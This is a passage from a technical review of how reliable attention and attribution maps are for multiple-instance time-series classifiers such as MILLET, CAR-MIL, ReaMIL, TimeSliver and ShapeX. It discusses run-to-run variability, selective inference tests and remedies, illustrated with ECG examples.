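On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of the training data or the dropout. The differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks compute their answers differently. None of their data were time series.

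With little training data, even accuracy varies between runs. Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, trained an attention network ten times on a public set of about 400 tissue slides, and its AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.907.

The map can also change within one run. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention weights of individual slides during training and found that they kept changing from epoch to epoch in four attention-based methods on two datasets. MILLET keeps the model weights from the epoch with the lowest training error, so a tiny difference in error could determine which map users see. Nobody appears to have measured whether MILLET's maps change in the same way.

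Rehman and Mondal's four MILLET runs had localisation scores within a few hundredths of one another, but their maps may still have highlighted different time points. A map that highlights the first half of a planted window gets a similar score to one that highlights the second half.

### The 2022 study on sets

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, counted how often accurate networks produce misleading attention maps. They built bags of 250 unordered instances from three kinds of data:

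- Gaussian: four random numbers per instance, with a different average for each population of instances.
- Digits: images of handwritten digits, where 3s and 9s are the important populations.
- Cells: 27 protein measurements per cell from breast tumours, where two types of basal cell are important.

Three rules defined a positive bag. Under the "one" rule, it contains population 1; under the "and" rule, it contains both populations 1 and 2; and under the "either" rule, it contains exactly one of the two.

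The networks learned from bag labels only and used the soft-max attention of Ilse and colleagues. For each of the nine tasks, Haab and colleagues chose the five designs with the best validation accuracy and trained each 100 times. In positive bags, they calculated the probability that a random important instance had a higher attention weight than a random unimportant one. They call this the IAUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, a misleading map is one with an IAUC of 0.65 or lower.

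| Data and rule | Mean IAUC | Misleading, single network | Misleading, average of 20 runs of one design | Misleading, average of 20 runs across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian, and | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian, either | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, one | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, and | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
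| Digits, either | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, one | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, and | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells, either | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Most single networks produced useful maps, but misleading maps were common when the label depended on two populations. Accuracy was a poor indicator of map quality, with a rank correlation with IAUC of 0.12 or less in seven of the nine tasks. Even among the most accurate tenth of the runs of one design, the best and worst IAUC could differ by 0.83.

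Averaging the attention weights of 20 runs removed the misleading maps in six tasks. It didn't help with the Gaussian "one" task, and Haab and colleagues report that it failed badly for some designs. Averaging across a mix of designs worked better in most cases. Haab and colleagues suspect that averaging fails when the runs agree poorly, and they suggest majority voting instead.

Averaging also lets a single network distort the map. Suppose two networks spread their attention evenly over 125 important instances, giving each a weight of 0.008, and a third puts half its attention on one unimportant instance. In the average, that instance has a weight of about 0.17, more than 25 times that of any important instance. The IAUC would barely change, but the darkest spot on the map would mark an unimportant instance. Averaging each instance's rank instead of its weight avoids this.

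The tasks could also be solved easily without attention. In the Gaussian "one" task, the two population means are 2 standard deviations apart, and about half the instances in a positive bag are important. Averaging a bag's 250 instances therefore separates positive from negative bags almost perfectly, because a cut-off midway between their expected averages is more than five standard errors from each. A network with equal weights would have an IAUC of 0.5 and still classify nearly every bag correctly. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could not serve as an explanation in this situation.

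A short event in an ECG might make a network concentrate its attention more. Haab and colleagues report that their results held for other proportions except in extreme cases, such as very rare populations, and a single premature beat resembles those cases. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for time series.

The study is four years old, and nobody appears to have directly replicated its 100-run design on either sets or time series. *CAR-MIL* later tested ordinary attention on synthetic bags with known evidence and found that it matched the evidence less well than attention trained with an additional constraint. This compares training methods and doesn't show how often an accurate network's attention map is misleading.

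### Combining five MILLET networks

Early and colleagues computed AOPCR, their removal-test score, on the 85 UCR datasets for single networks and for MILLET's combinations of five. The last two columns show how much combining the networks changed the score on the other backbones.

| Map | ResNet, single | ResNet, combined | Change on FCN | Change on InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling (CAM) | 6.34 | 6.45 | +0.02 | +0.75 |
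| Attention | 0.62 | 1.51 | +0.50 | −0.03 |
| Instance | 6.34 | 5.90 | +0.06 | −0.29 |
| Additive | 6.53 | 5.87 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Conjunctive | 6.44 | 6.01 | +0.14 | +0.21 |

On ResNet, combining the networks lowered the scores of all three of MILLET's contribution maps by 0.43 to 0.66. Early and colleagues note the drop but don't explain it.

Disagreement between the networks could produce it. If the combined logit is the average of five logits, then for any ordering O of the time points,

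AOPC(combined, O) = [AOPC₁(O) + … + AOPC₅(O)] / 5

Suppose each network's own map gives the ordering that lowers its logit fastest. One ordering shared by all five networks can then at best equal the average of their separate scores, and it does so only if it lowers each network's logit as fast as that network's own ordering. In the premature-beat example, one network's logit may fall by 4 when the early beat is removed, and another's may fall by 4 when the pause is removed. Removing the beat then lowers the average of their logits by only 2.

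Averaging can also raise the score. If single maps are noisy, the average map ranks the time points better than each network's own map. That may be why CAM improved by 0.75 on InceptionTime. The published figures show only the net result of the two effects. Someone could separate them without new training by testing each of the five networks twice, removing time points from the input once in the order of the network's own map and once in the shared order.

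A lower AOPCR is therefore not a reason to reject the combined map. With conjunctive pooling, the average of the five contribution maps adds up exactly to the combined logit, so it is the right map when the combined model makes the predictions. If a hospital deploys only one of the five networks, the combined map is unsuitable because it may highlight a pause that does not affect that network's prediction.

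### Three datasets and six steps

Early and colleagues also computed AOPCR at each step of their three-dataset experiment, in which they added MILLET's components to InceptionTime one at a time.

| Model | BeetleFly | Lightning7 | FaceAll | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.12 | 4.09 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| + conjunctive pooling | −0.74 | 3.99 | 0.86 | 1.37 |
| + position encoding | −1.98 | 3.86 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
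| + replicate padding | −1.93 | 4.09 | 4.02 | 2.06 |
| + dropout | 1.24 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| + combining five networks | 0.79 | 4.19 | 3.59 | 2.85 |

The means suggest that the new pooling head and the position encoding made the maps worse, but that replicate padding (repeating the boundary values) and dropout improved them by more.

Each large gain came almost entirely from one dataset. FaceAll accounted for 92% of the gain from padding, and BeetleFly for 96% of the gain from dropout. The score on Lightning7 stayed between 3.86 and 4.25 throughout. Replacing either FaceAll or BeetleFly with another dataset might have made the corresponding component seem unimportant.

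These are also the datasets on which MILLET had improved accuracy most. The new components probably changed the networks more than usual there, so their effects on the maps may also be unusual. The order of the steps matters too, since dropout, for example, might do little for a model without position encoding. AOPCR also grows with the size of the logits, so a component can raise it just by making the network more confident. The table doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so the smaller changes between steps can't be compared with that variation.

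Single InceptionTime networks scored higher with conjunctive pooling than with average pooling on all 85 datasets. The components together therefore seem to help this backbone, but how much each one contributes is unknown.

A better experiment would start from the complete model and remove one component at a time, on datasets chosen at random. Training five versions of the model five times each on 20 datasets would take 500 runs. If each run took ten minutes, as it did for Early and colleagues on the medium-sized Fish dataset, the experiment would take about 83 hours on one graphics processor.

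### Agreement for the wrong reason

If ten runs highlight the same stretch, they may all have learned the same shortcut, or they may all be biased towards the same position. In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) tested how well position alone identifies the slices of a CT scan that show an injury or disease. They compared a fixed bell curve that ignores the image and is centred on the middle slice with the attention weights of networks trained on one label per scan. On head, chest and abdominal scans, the bell curve located the positive slices better than existing attention-based networks did, because those slices tend to lie near the middle.

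Ten copies of the bell curve would agree perfectly, although none of them uses the scan. Zero padding could similarly lead repeated training runs on time series to favour the same positions, since it drew MILLET's maps towards the ends.

Two training runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the particular input, and *AtomEx* (2026) includes a comparison that can detect this. The method trains a simpler model to imitate an image classifier and sorts the pixels into groups. To check whether three training runs gave the same groups, the researchers matched the groups from two runs on the same image, then repeated the matching with the second run's groups taken from a different image. For pictures of beagles, 73% of the pixels that both runs counted as positive lay in matching groups when the image was the same, compared with 29% when the images differed. For school buses, the figures were 87%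 and 35%. Only the agreement above 29% for beagles and 35% for school buses reflects the particular image.

### Is the highlighted instance unusual?

Repeating the training run produces a different network to apply to the same recording. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) instead keep the network fixed and test whether a highlighted instance differs from normal ones by more than random noise.

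Their test starts with a patch of a tissue slide whose attention score exceeds a threshold. It finds the most similar patches in a separate collection of normal tissue and takes the most central of these as the reference. The model treats each patch as a fixed signal plus random noise. The null hypothesis is

signal of the highlighted patch = signal of the reference patch

The test measures the distance between the two patches. A p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The naive calculation assumes that someone chose both patches before looking at the data, but the data determined both choices.

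A simplified case with one number per instance shows the problem. Suppose the network highlights only values more than 3 standard deviations above normal, and pure noise happens to produce 3.2. The naive p-value is the probability that noise exceeds 3.2, about 0.0007, which looks like strong evidence. But nobody would have tested the value if it had been below 3. The right comparison is with other noise that would also have passed the threshold:

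P(Z ≥ 3.2 | Z ≥ 3) = 0.00069 / 0.00135 ≈ 0.51

Here Z is a standard normal variable. Selective inference applies this reasoning to the choice of the patch and the choice of its reference.

Choosing a similar reference has the opposite effect, because it makes the distance smaller and the naive p-value too large. In Hashimoto and colleagues' standard synthetic experiments, this effect dominated, so the naive test rejected true null hypotheses less often than the intended 5%. When they raised the threshold so that only about one normal instance in 10,000 passed, the naive test rejected far too often. The selective test's rejection rate stayed close to 5% in both settings.

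On real slides, the selective test found a significant difference for 3.7% of 297 highlighted patches from normal tissue and 57.0% of 1,962 highlighted patches from slides with tumours. A highlighted patch from a tumour slide may contain normal tissue, so the 57.0% is not a detection rate.

A significant result means that the highlighted patch differs from its reference. It doesn't show that the prediction depends on the patch, because the test doesn't involve changing the patch to see whether the class score falls. In an ECG, a burst of electrical interference could receive high attention and differ significantly from every normal stretch, yet have a class score near zero and hardly affect the logit. The result also doesn't show that the difference is a sign of disease or that another training run would highlight the same patch.

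Applying the test to ECGs would also require a different noise model. Hashimoto and colleagues assume independent noise of equal size in every input value, but drift and mains hum affect neighbouring measurements together. A team would probably have to test segments, since a single measurement rarely looks abnormal by itself.

### A procedure for repeated runs

1. Train the chosen design ten times on the same training data. If one run in ten gives a misleading map, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one, ten runs 65% and 29 runs 95%. Five runs can therefore reveal frequent disagreement but easily miss a rare failure. Apicella and colleagues advise recording separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout.

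2. Hold back some training data and use them to exclude runs that are clearly less accurate. Set the limit, such as two percentage points below the best run, before looking at any maps. From the remaining runs, save the maps of the last few epochs as well as the final one.

3. Train five more networks with one change of design, such as different padding or no position encoding. If the highlighted stretch moves, the original runs may have agreed because of the design.

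4. Compare the maps of two runs for the same class, using only recordings for which both predict that class. Calculate the overlap of their top 10% of time points. Then smooth both maps over about 20 time points and repeat the calculation. A much higher overlap after smoothing means that the runs highlight the same neighbourhood but place the contributions slightly differently.

5. Calculate the overlap again with the second map taken from another recording of the same class. The agreement specific to the recording is

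(overlap for the same recording − overlap for different recordings) / (1 − overlap for different recordings)

With overlaps of 0.60 and 0.35, this is 0.38. If recordings start at arbitrary times, the 0.35 suggests that the runs tend to highlight the same positions, but if every recording starts at the same point in an event, the overlap may be genuine.

6. When two runs disagree, remove time points from each network in the order of its own map and then in the order of the other's. If each score falls faster under the network's own map, the two networks probably rely on different evidence. If the order makes little difference, the disagreement between the maps matters less than it appears to.

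The report to users should start with the map of the network that makes the predictions, since the other runs can't show what that network relies on. The team can also plot, beside it, the share of runs in which each time point reached the top 10%. Apicella and colleagues recommend this kind of measure because an average map can hide disagreement. They also advise treating a case as uncertain when good networks disagree strongly about it. If the runs predict different classes, users need to know that before they see any map.

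The report might state that the deployed network relies on the premature beat, while four of ten equally accurate networks highlighted the pause after it. A cardiologist looking for the full abnormality should examine both the beat and the pause. An engineer who wants to know when the deployed network will fail should first test recordings in which the beat is hard to detect but the pause is clear.

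## What to do when a map fails its tests

A team whose map fails a test should first find out whether the map or the model is at fault, because if the model relies on an artefact, a better explanation will still point to the artefact. The team can then train the attention differently, build a model that decides from a small selected part of the recording, or use another kind of explanation.

### Training attention with an opposing branch

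*CAR-MIL* keeps the attention design of Ilse and colleagues as its factual branch and adds a second attention network, the counterfactual branch. Both branches receive the same embeddings, and the same classifier turns each branch's weighted average into logits, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the attention weights. The factual branch supplies the model's actual prediction.

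Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L(class) + α × L(difference) + λ × L(distance)

L(class) is the usual classification error of the factual branch. L(difference) subtracts the counterfactual logits from the factual ones and is small when the true class has the largest difference. L(distance) measures how far apart the two branches' raw attention scores are. The counterfactual branch therefore learns to weaken the prediction of the true class through small changes in attention, while the factual branch learns to favour the instances that support that class.

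For a linear classifier, the supplement to *CAR-MIL* derives which changes have the most effect. If rⱼ is the raw attention score of instance j before the soft-max, then

∂logit(c) / ∂rⱼ = aⱼ × [sⱼ(c) − logit(c)]

An instance matters most when it already has a high weight and its own class score is far from the weighted average.

A high counterfactual weight does not necessarily mark evidence against the class. Suppose three instances have equal weights and, taken alone, favour the true class over its nearest rival by 5, 1 and 0. The average lead is 2. Moving weight from the first instance to the second lowers this lead, even though the second also supports the true class. The counterfactual branch can also predict the same class as the factual branch while L(difference) is low. For example, if the factual logits are 6 and 1 and the counterfactual logits are 3 and 1, L(difference) is only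 0.05.

Tests of the method used digit bags in which the evidence is known. Four Bags has the classes "8 but no 9", "9 but no 8", "both" and "neither". In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent.

| Ranking of the digits | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, combined | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, combined |
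|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Plain attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Plain network, each digit tested alone | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

On Four Bags, plain attention scored 53.1 for supporting and refuting evidence combined, and CAR-MIL scored 89.7. Both scored 86.8 on supporting evidence alone, so the whole gain comes from refuting evidence. The combined score is the average of the two kinds, so plain attention must have scored 19.4 on refuting evidence and CAR-MIL 92.6.

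Plain attention was unlikely to score well on refuting evidence. It gives each digit one weight, so the researchers reversed its ranking and treated the least attended digits as the strongest refuting evidence. But an 8 supports the class "8 but no 9" and refutes the class "neither". Across the four classes, the same 8s and 9s are both supporting and refuting evidence, so reversing a good ranking puts the refuting digits last. Without the reversal, plain attention would probably have scored close to 86.8 on refuting evidence too.

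Passing each digit through the plain network as a bag of one also achieves most of the gain, without retraining, with a combined score of 87.7. On Adjacent Pairs, where a digit's meaning depends on the others in the bag, this method scored 78.5 and CAR-MIL scored 84.6, though CAR-MIL's score had a standard deviation of 5.2 over ten runs.

On tissue slides with marked tumours, the score for locating tumour patches rose from 93.2 with plain attention to 94.8 with one version of the distance loss, and fell to 91.7 with another. The TransMIL result is more relevant to TimeMIL, because both models combine evidence in a class token through approximate self-attention. TransMIL classified the slides almost perfectly, but its attention scored only 28.2 for locating tumour patches. Adding the counterfactual branch raised that score to 32.6.

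As the researchers removed the top-ranked patches, *CAR-MIL*'s confidence fell smoothly, while the plain network's did not fall steadily. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two branches, so the test doesn't show that its factual attention map alone would do as well.

Nobody appears to have tested CAR-MIL on time series. MILLET's attention pooling already provides signed contributions, so a team using it has little reason to try CAR-MIL just to recover the sign. The team would have a stronger reason if the meaning of one stretch of the series depended on another, as in Adjacent Pairs.

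### Making the model decide from a small part

If a model reaches its decision from a few selected instances, a user can test whether those instances are enough. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) adds a selection head to a trained pathology network. The head scores each patch from 0 to 1. Multiplying the patches by their scores produces a "keep" bag, and multiplying them by one minus their scores produces a "drop" bag. The same network then classifies the full, keep and drop bags.

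Training combines five losses:

- The full loss penalises a wrong class for the full bag.
- The sufficiency loss penalises a wrong class for the keep bag, and a true-class probability below a chosen threshold.
- The exclusion loss penalises the drop bag if it still gives the true class more than a small probability.
- The contiguity loss penalises selected patches that lie far apart.
- The budget loss penalises a high average selection score.

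To measure the result, Jung and colleagues revealed the patches in order of their scores. On lung cancer slides with about 6,000 patches each, an average of 8.2 patches brought the probability of the true class to 0.90. That probability averaged 0.864 over all the shares of patches revealed, from none to the full slide. The network's AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.983, so the selection did not reduce accuracy.

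Jung and colleagues give no value for the original network to compare with the figure of 8.2, because they hold that the measure requires a selection head. But attention weights also rank patches, so they could have obtained a baseline by revealing the original network's patches in that order. Without one, the result doesn't show that the extra training reduced the number of patches needed. The measure also has no value for a slide that never reaches 0.90, so readers need to know how many slides did.

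In the ablation experiment, the complete method had an average selection score of 0.002, or about 12 patches. Confidence was 0.119 lower with the keep bag alone than with the full bag, so the selection was not quite sufficient. With the drop bag, the probability of the true class was 0.000. Leaving out the sufficiency, exclusion or contiguity loss raised the average score to between 0.847 and 0.923, so the network kept almost everything.

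More than one part of an input can be enough to justify its label. For example, an ECG labelled "contains a premature beat" may contain two. With the exclusion loss, the rest of the slide no longer supports the class, and its probability falls to 0.000. This shows only that the network has stopped responding to signs of the cancer type there. A lung tumour usually covers far more than 12 patches, so the rest of the slide almost certainly still contains those signs.

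With ECGs, the same loss could do harm. If the head selects one of two premature beats, the exclusion loss trains the network to predict that the class is absent when only the other beat remains. This conflicts with every training recording that has a single premature beat and the same label. Selecting both beats would avoid the conflict, but the contiguity loss penalizes that. For beats at 2 and 8 seconds, the average squared distance from their midpoint is 9, compared with almost 0 for a single beat. A team whose data contain repeated or widespread evidence should therefore leave out both losses.

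Sufficiency doesn't protect against shortcuts either. The artefact in the first second of the hypertrophy recordings is short and continuous, and it may be enough for the prediction, so it could satisfy all five losses.

Jung and colleagues tested only tissue slides, where a separate network encodes each patch independently. In a time-series classifier, the backbone mixes measurements before a head such as Rehman and Mondal's top-k pooling selects anything, so a fair test has to go back to the original signal and replace everything outside the selected stretch. To look for alternatives, the team can then replace the selected stretch and search the rest of the signal for another stretch that restores the prediction.

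### A classifier built from short segments

Instead of changing how a model selects time points, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, changed the classifier itself. It cuts the series into short overlapping segments and describes each in two ways. A single convolutional layer computes learned features, where Qₖ(j) is feature j of segment k. A fixed procedure sorts the measurements into bins by value, and Zₖ(i) is the share of segment k's measurements in bin i. The model multiplies the two descriptions and sums over the segments:

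P(i, j) = Σ Zₖ(i) × Qₖ(j)

A linear layer then computes the logits from P. With wᵢⱼ(c) as its weights, segment k adds

Σ wᵢⱼ(c) × Zₖ(i) × Qₖ(j), summed over all i and j

to the logit of class c. On the sleep and machine-fault data described below, a segment covers ten time points. A highlight can therefore lie only a few time points from the measurements that produced it, whereas InceptionTime's receptive field covers 235.

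Pandey and colleagues alter this exact breakdown to produce the published map. They separate positive from negative terms and divide each term by its largest value in the series, so the scores no longer add up to the logit. The change improved localisation on two synthetic datasets, where the published scores reached 0.97 and 0.94, compared with 0.75 and 0.70 for a version that left positive and negative terms together.

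The table compares localisation on planted patterns, again by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Dataset | Random | Transformer attention | Attention × gradient | Best other method | TimeSliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.95 or 0.96 | 0.99 |

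Attention alone did no better than chance, although the transformer classified at least 95% of the series correctly. This is direct evidence from time series against reading attention weights as locations. However, Pandey and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer, not MILLET or TimeMIL.

The TimeSliver paper also tests its rankings on real data, by keeping only the highest-ranked time points and retraining on them. For sleep stages in brain recordings, accuracy averaged over kept shares from 0 to 20% was 72.6% with TimeSliver, 71.2% with Integrated Gradients, 46.4% with attention and 46.7% with a random choice. TimeSliver's lead of 1.4 percentage points over the best alternative is much smaller than its lead on planted patterns.

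Accuracy averaged 84% over every share from 0 to 100%, but only 73% for the four types of network trained on complete recordings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the complete recordings contain misleading segments. But as in the retraining test of Xie and colleagues, the position of the gaps may have revealed the class. Retraining with every kept value set to 1 would show whether it did.

The other test comes closer to measuring what a network relies on. On the sleep data, masking the 2% of time points with the strongest negative scores raised the predicted class's logit by 0.26 with TimeSliver's scores, 0.16 with Integrated Gradients and 0.06 with attention. On the machine-fault and animal-sound data, the change was close to zero. These results are averages over four types of network, so much of the evidence concerns networks other than the one TimeSliver's scores describe.

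Switching to TimeSliver can reduce accuracy. It classified 72% of the sleep recordings and 88% of the machine-fault recordings correctly, compared with 78% and 92% for a convolutional network. Across 26 datasets with several variables, though, it averaged 75.6% accuracy, slightly above InceptionTime's 74.3%.

### Testing whole shapes in an existing model

A hospital that can't replace its classifier needs a method that can explain it without changing it. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses shapelets, short patterns that help to distinguish the classes. The method learns a small set of shapelets from the training data and marks the segments of a recording that match them. It then runs the existing model on versions of the recording that keep different combinations of these segments and replace the others with straight lines.

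Each segment's score is its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the segment joins a set of others. For two segments A and B, with f as the model's output,

φ(A) = ½ [f(A) − f(none)] + ½ [f(A and B) − f(B)]

Suppose A and B are premature beats, and f is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. Removing one beat at a time would give both a score of 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each 0.5. But the Shapley values would also be 0.5 if the model needed both beats. Listing the outputs for all four combinations of A and B shows which case applies. To save computation, ShapeX combines only segments connected in time, so two distant beats may need a separate test.

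The final map uses the absolute value of each segment's Shapley value, φ, and spreads it evenly over the segment, so the map has no sign. Plotting φ before this step shows whether a segment supported the class.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with MILLET. In the synthetic MCC datasets, the class depends on how many copies of a pattern the series contains.

| Data and model explained | MILLET | Best other method | ShapeX |
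|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, transformer | 0.302 | 0.660 | 0.723 |
| MCC-E, transformer | 0.173 | 0.476 | 0.641 |
| MCC-H, transformer | 0.302 | 0.639 | 0.811 |
| MCC-E, MultiRocket | 0.236 | 0.414 | 0.613 |

It is unclear what these figures measure, though they look very bad for MILLET. MILLET explains only its own predictions, but Huang and colleagues list it among gradient-based methods for explaining other models and do not describe how they applied it to a transformer or to MultiRocket. The comparison therefore can't replace a test of MILLET's map on MILLET itself.

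The ECG score can also penalize a correct map, because the marked regions are QRS complexes, the tall deflections of each heartbeat, while the task is to detect atrial fibrillation. A map would lose points for highlighting the stretch before a beat where the P wave is missing, even though its absence is a sign of atrial fibrillation.

To test reliance, Huang and colleagues masked the lowest-ranked time points in 112 UCR datasets and measured how well the model still separated the classes. This tests whether the remaining time points are sufficient. ShapeX had the best average at every level of masking. Part of its advantage may come from keeping whole segments, since a map with scattered highlights leaves the model with a badly fragmented signal.

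ShapeX may also need tuning for each dataset, including the number and length of the shapelets and the matching threshold. On the ECG data, leaving out the loss that makes shapelets resemble real segments reduced the score from 0.723 to 0.240. The method learns its shapelets from the class labels, without using the model it explains, so it may miss a feature that only the model uses. A simple check is to mask all the matched segments at once. If the prediction does not change, the model relies on something outside them.

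### Choosing a response by the failure

A map with the wrong sign is the easiest to correct. If the model uses attention pooling and a linear classifier, the team should plot signed contributions from the existing model. For TimeMIL, the team can multiply the attention weights by their gradients, then mask a sample of highlighted stretches to check the sign. If the team already uses a contribution map and removing a supporting stretch raises the class score, it should compare that score with the runner-up's and try a second replacement for the stretch before concluding that the map is wrong. CAR-MIL is a last resort here because its counterfactual map can highlight weak support as well as opposition.

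When a map highlights the wrong place, replacing the planted pattern with the original measurements helps to identify the cause. If the class score falls, the model relies on the pattern and the map has misplaced it. Switching to TimeSliver or to a backbone with a shorter receptive field may then help, and ShapeX is an option if the model can't be changed. If the score doesn't fall, the map may be correctly showing that the model uses something else. Xie and colleagues point out that even when a model's logit splits exactly into contributions, these can correctly show that the model relies on background noise. The remedy in that case is to retrain the model on changed data, for example with the artefact removed or added equally to all classes.

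Maps that differ between runs are a reason to change methods only if they also fail tests on the networks that produced them. Forcing a method to make a small selection doesn't guarantee that its runs will agree. On breast cancer slides, ReaMIL needed an average of 16.0 patches, with a standard deviation of 11.8 over three runs. ShapeX trains its own shapelets, so a team that adopts it has to repeat that training too.

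If removing the highlighted stretch doesn't change the prediction, the team should keep only that stretch and replace the rest. If the prediction still stays the same, the stretch is sufficient and the recording probably contains the same evidence elsewhere. The team can then find the duplicates by removing several stretches together or computing Shapley values for them. If the prediction disappears, the highlighted stretch is neither necessary nor sufficient. A class defined by the absence of a pattern is an exception, because the model may predict it even when every stretch has been replaced. For other classes, when a map fails both tests, the team should try a contribution map or ShapeX on the same model. If that fails the same tests, the team should show users the prediction without a map.
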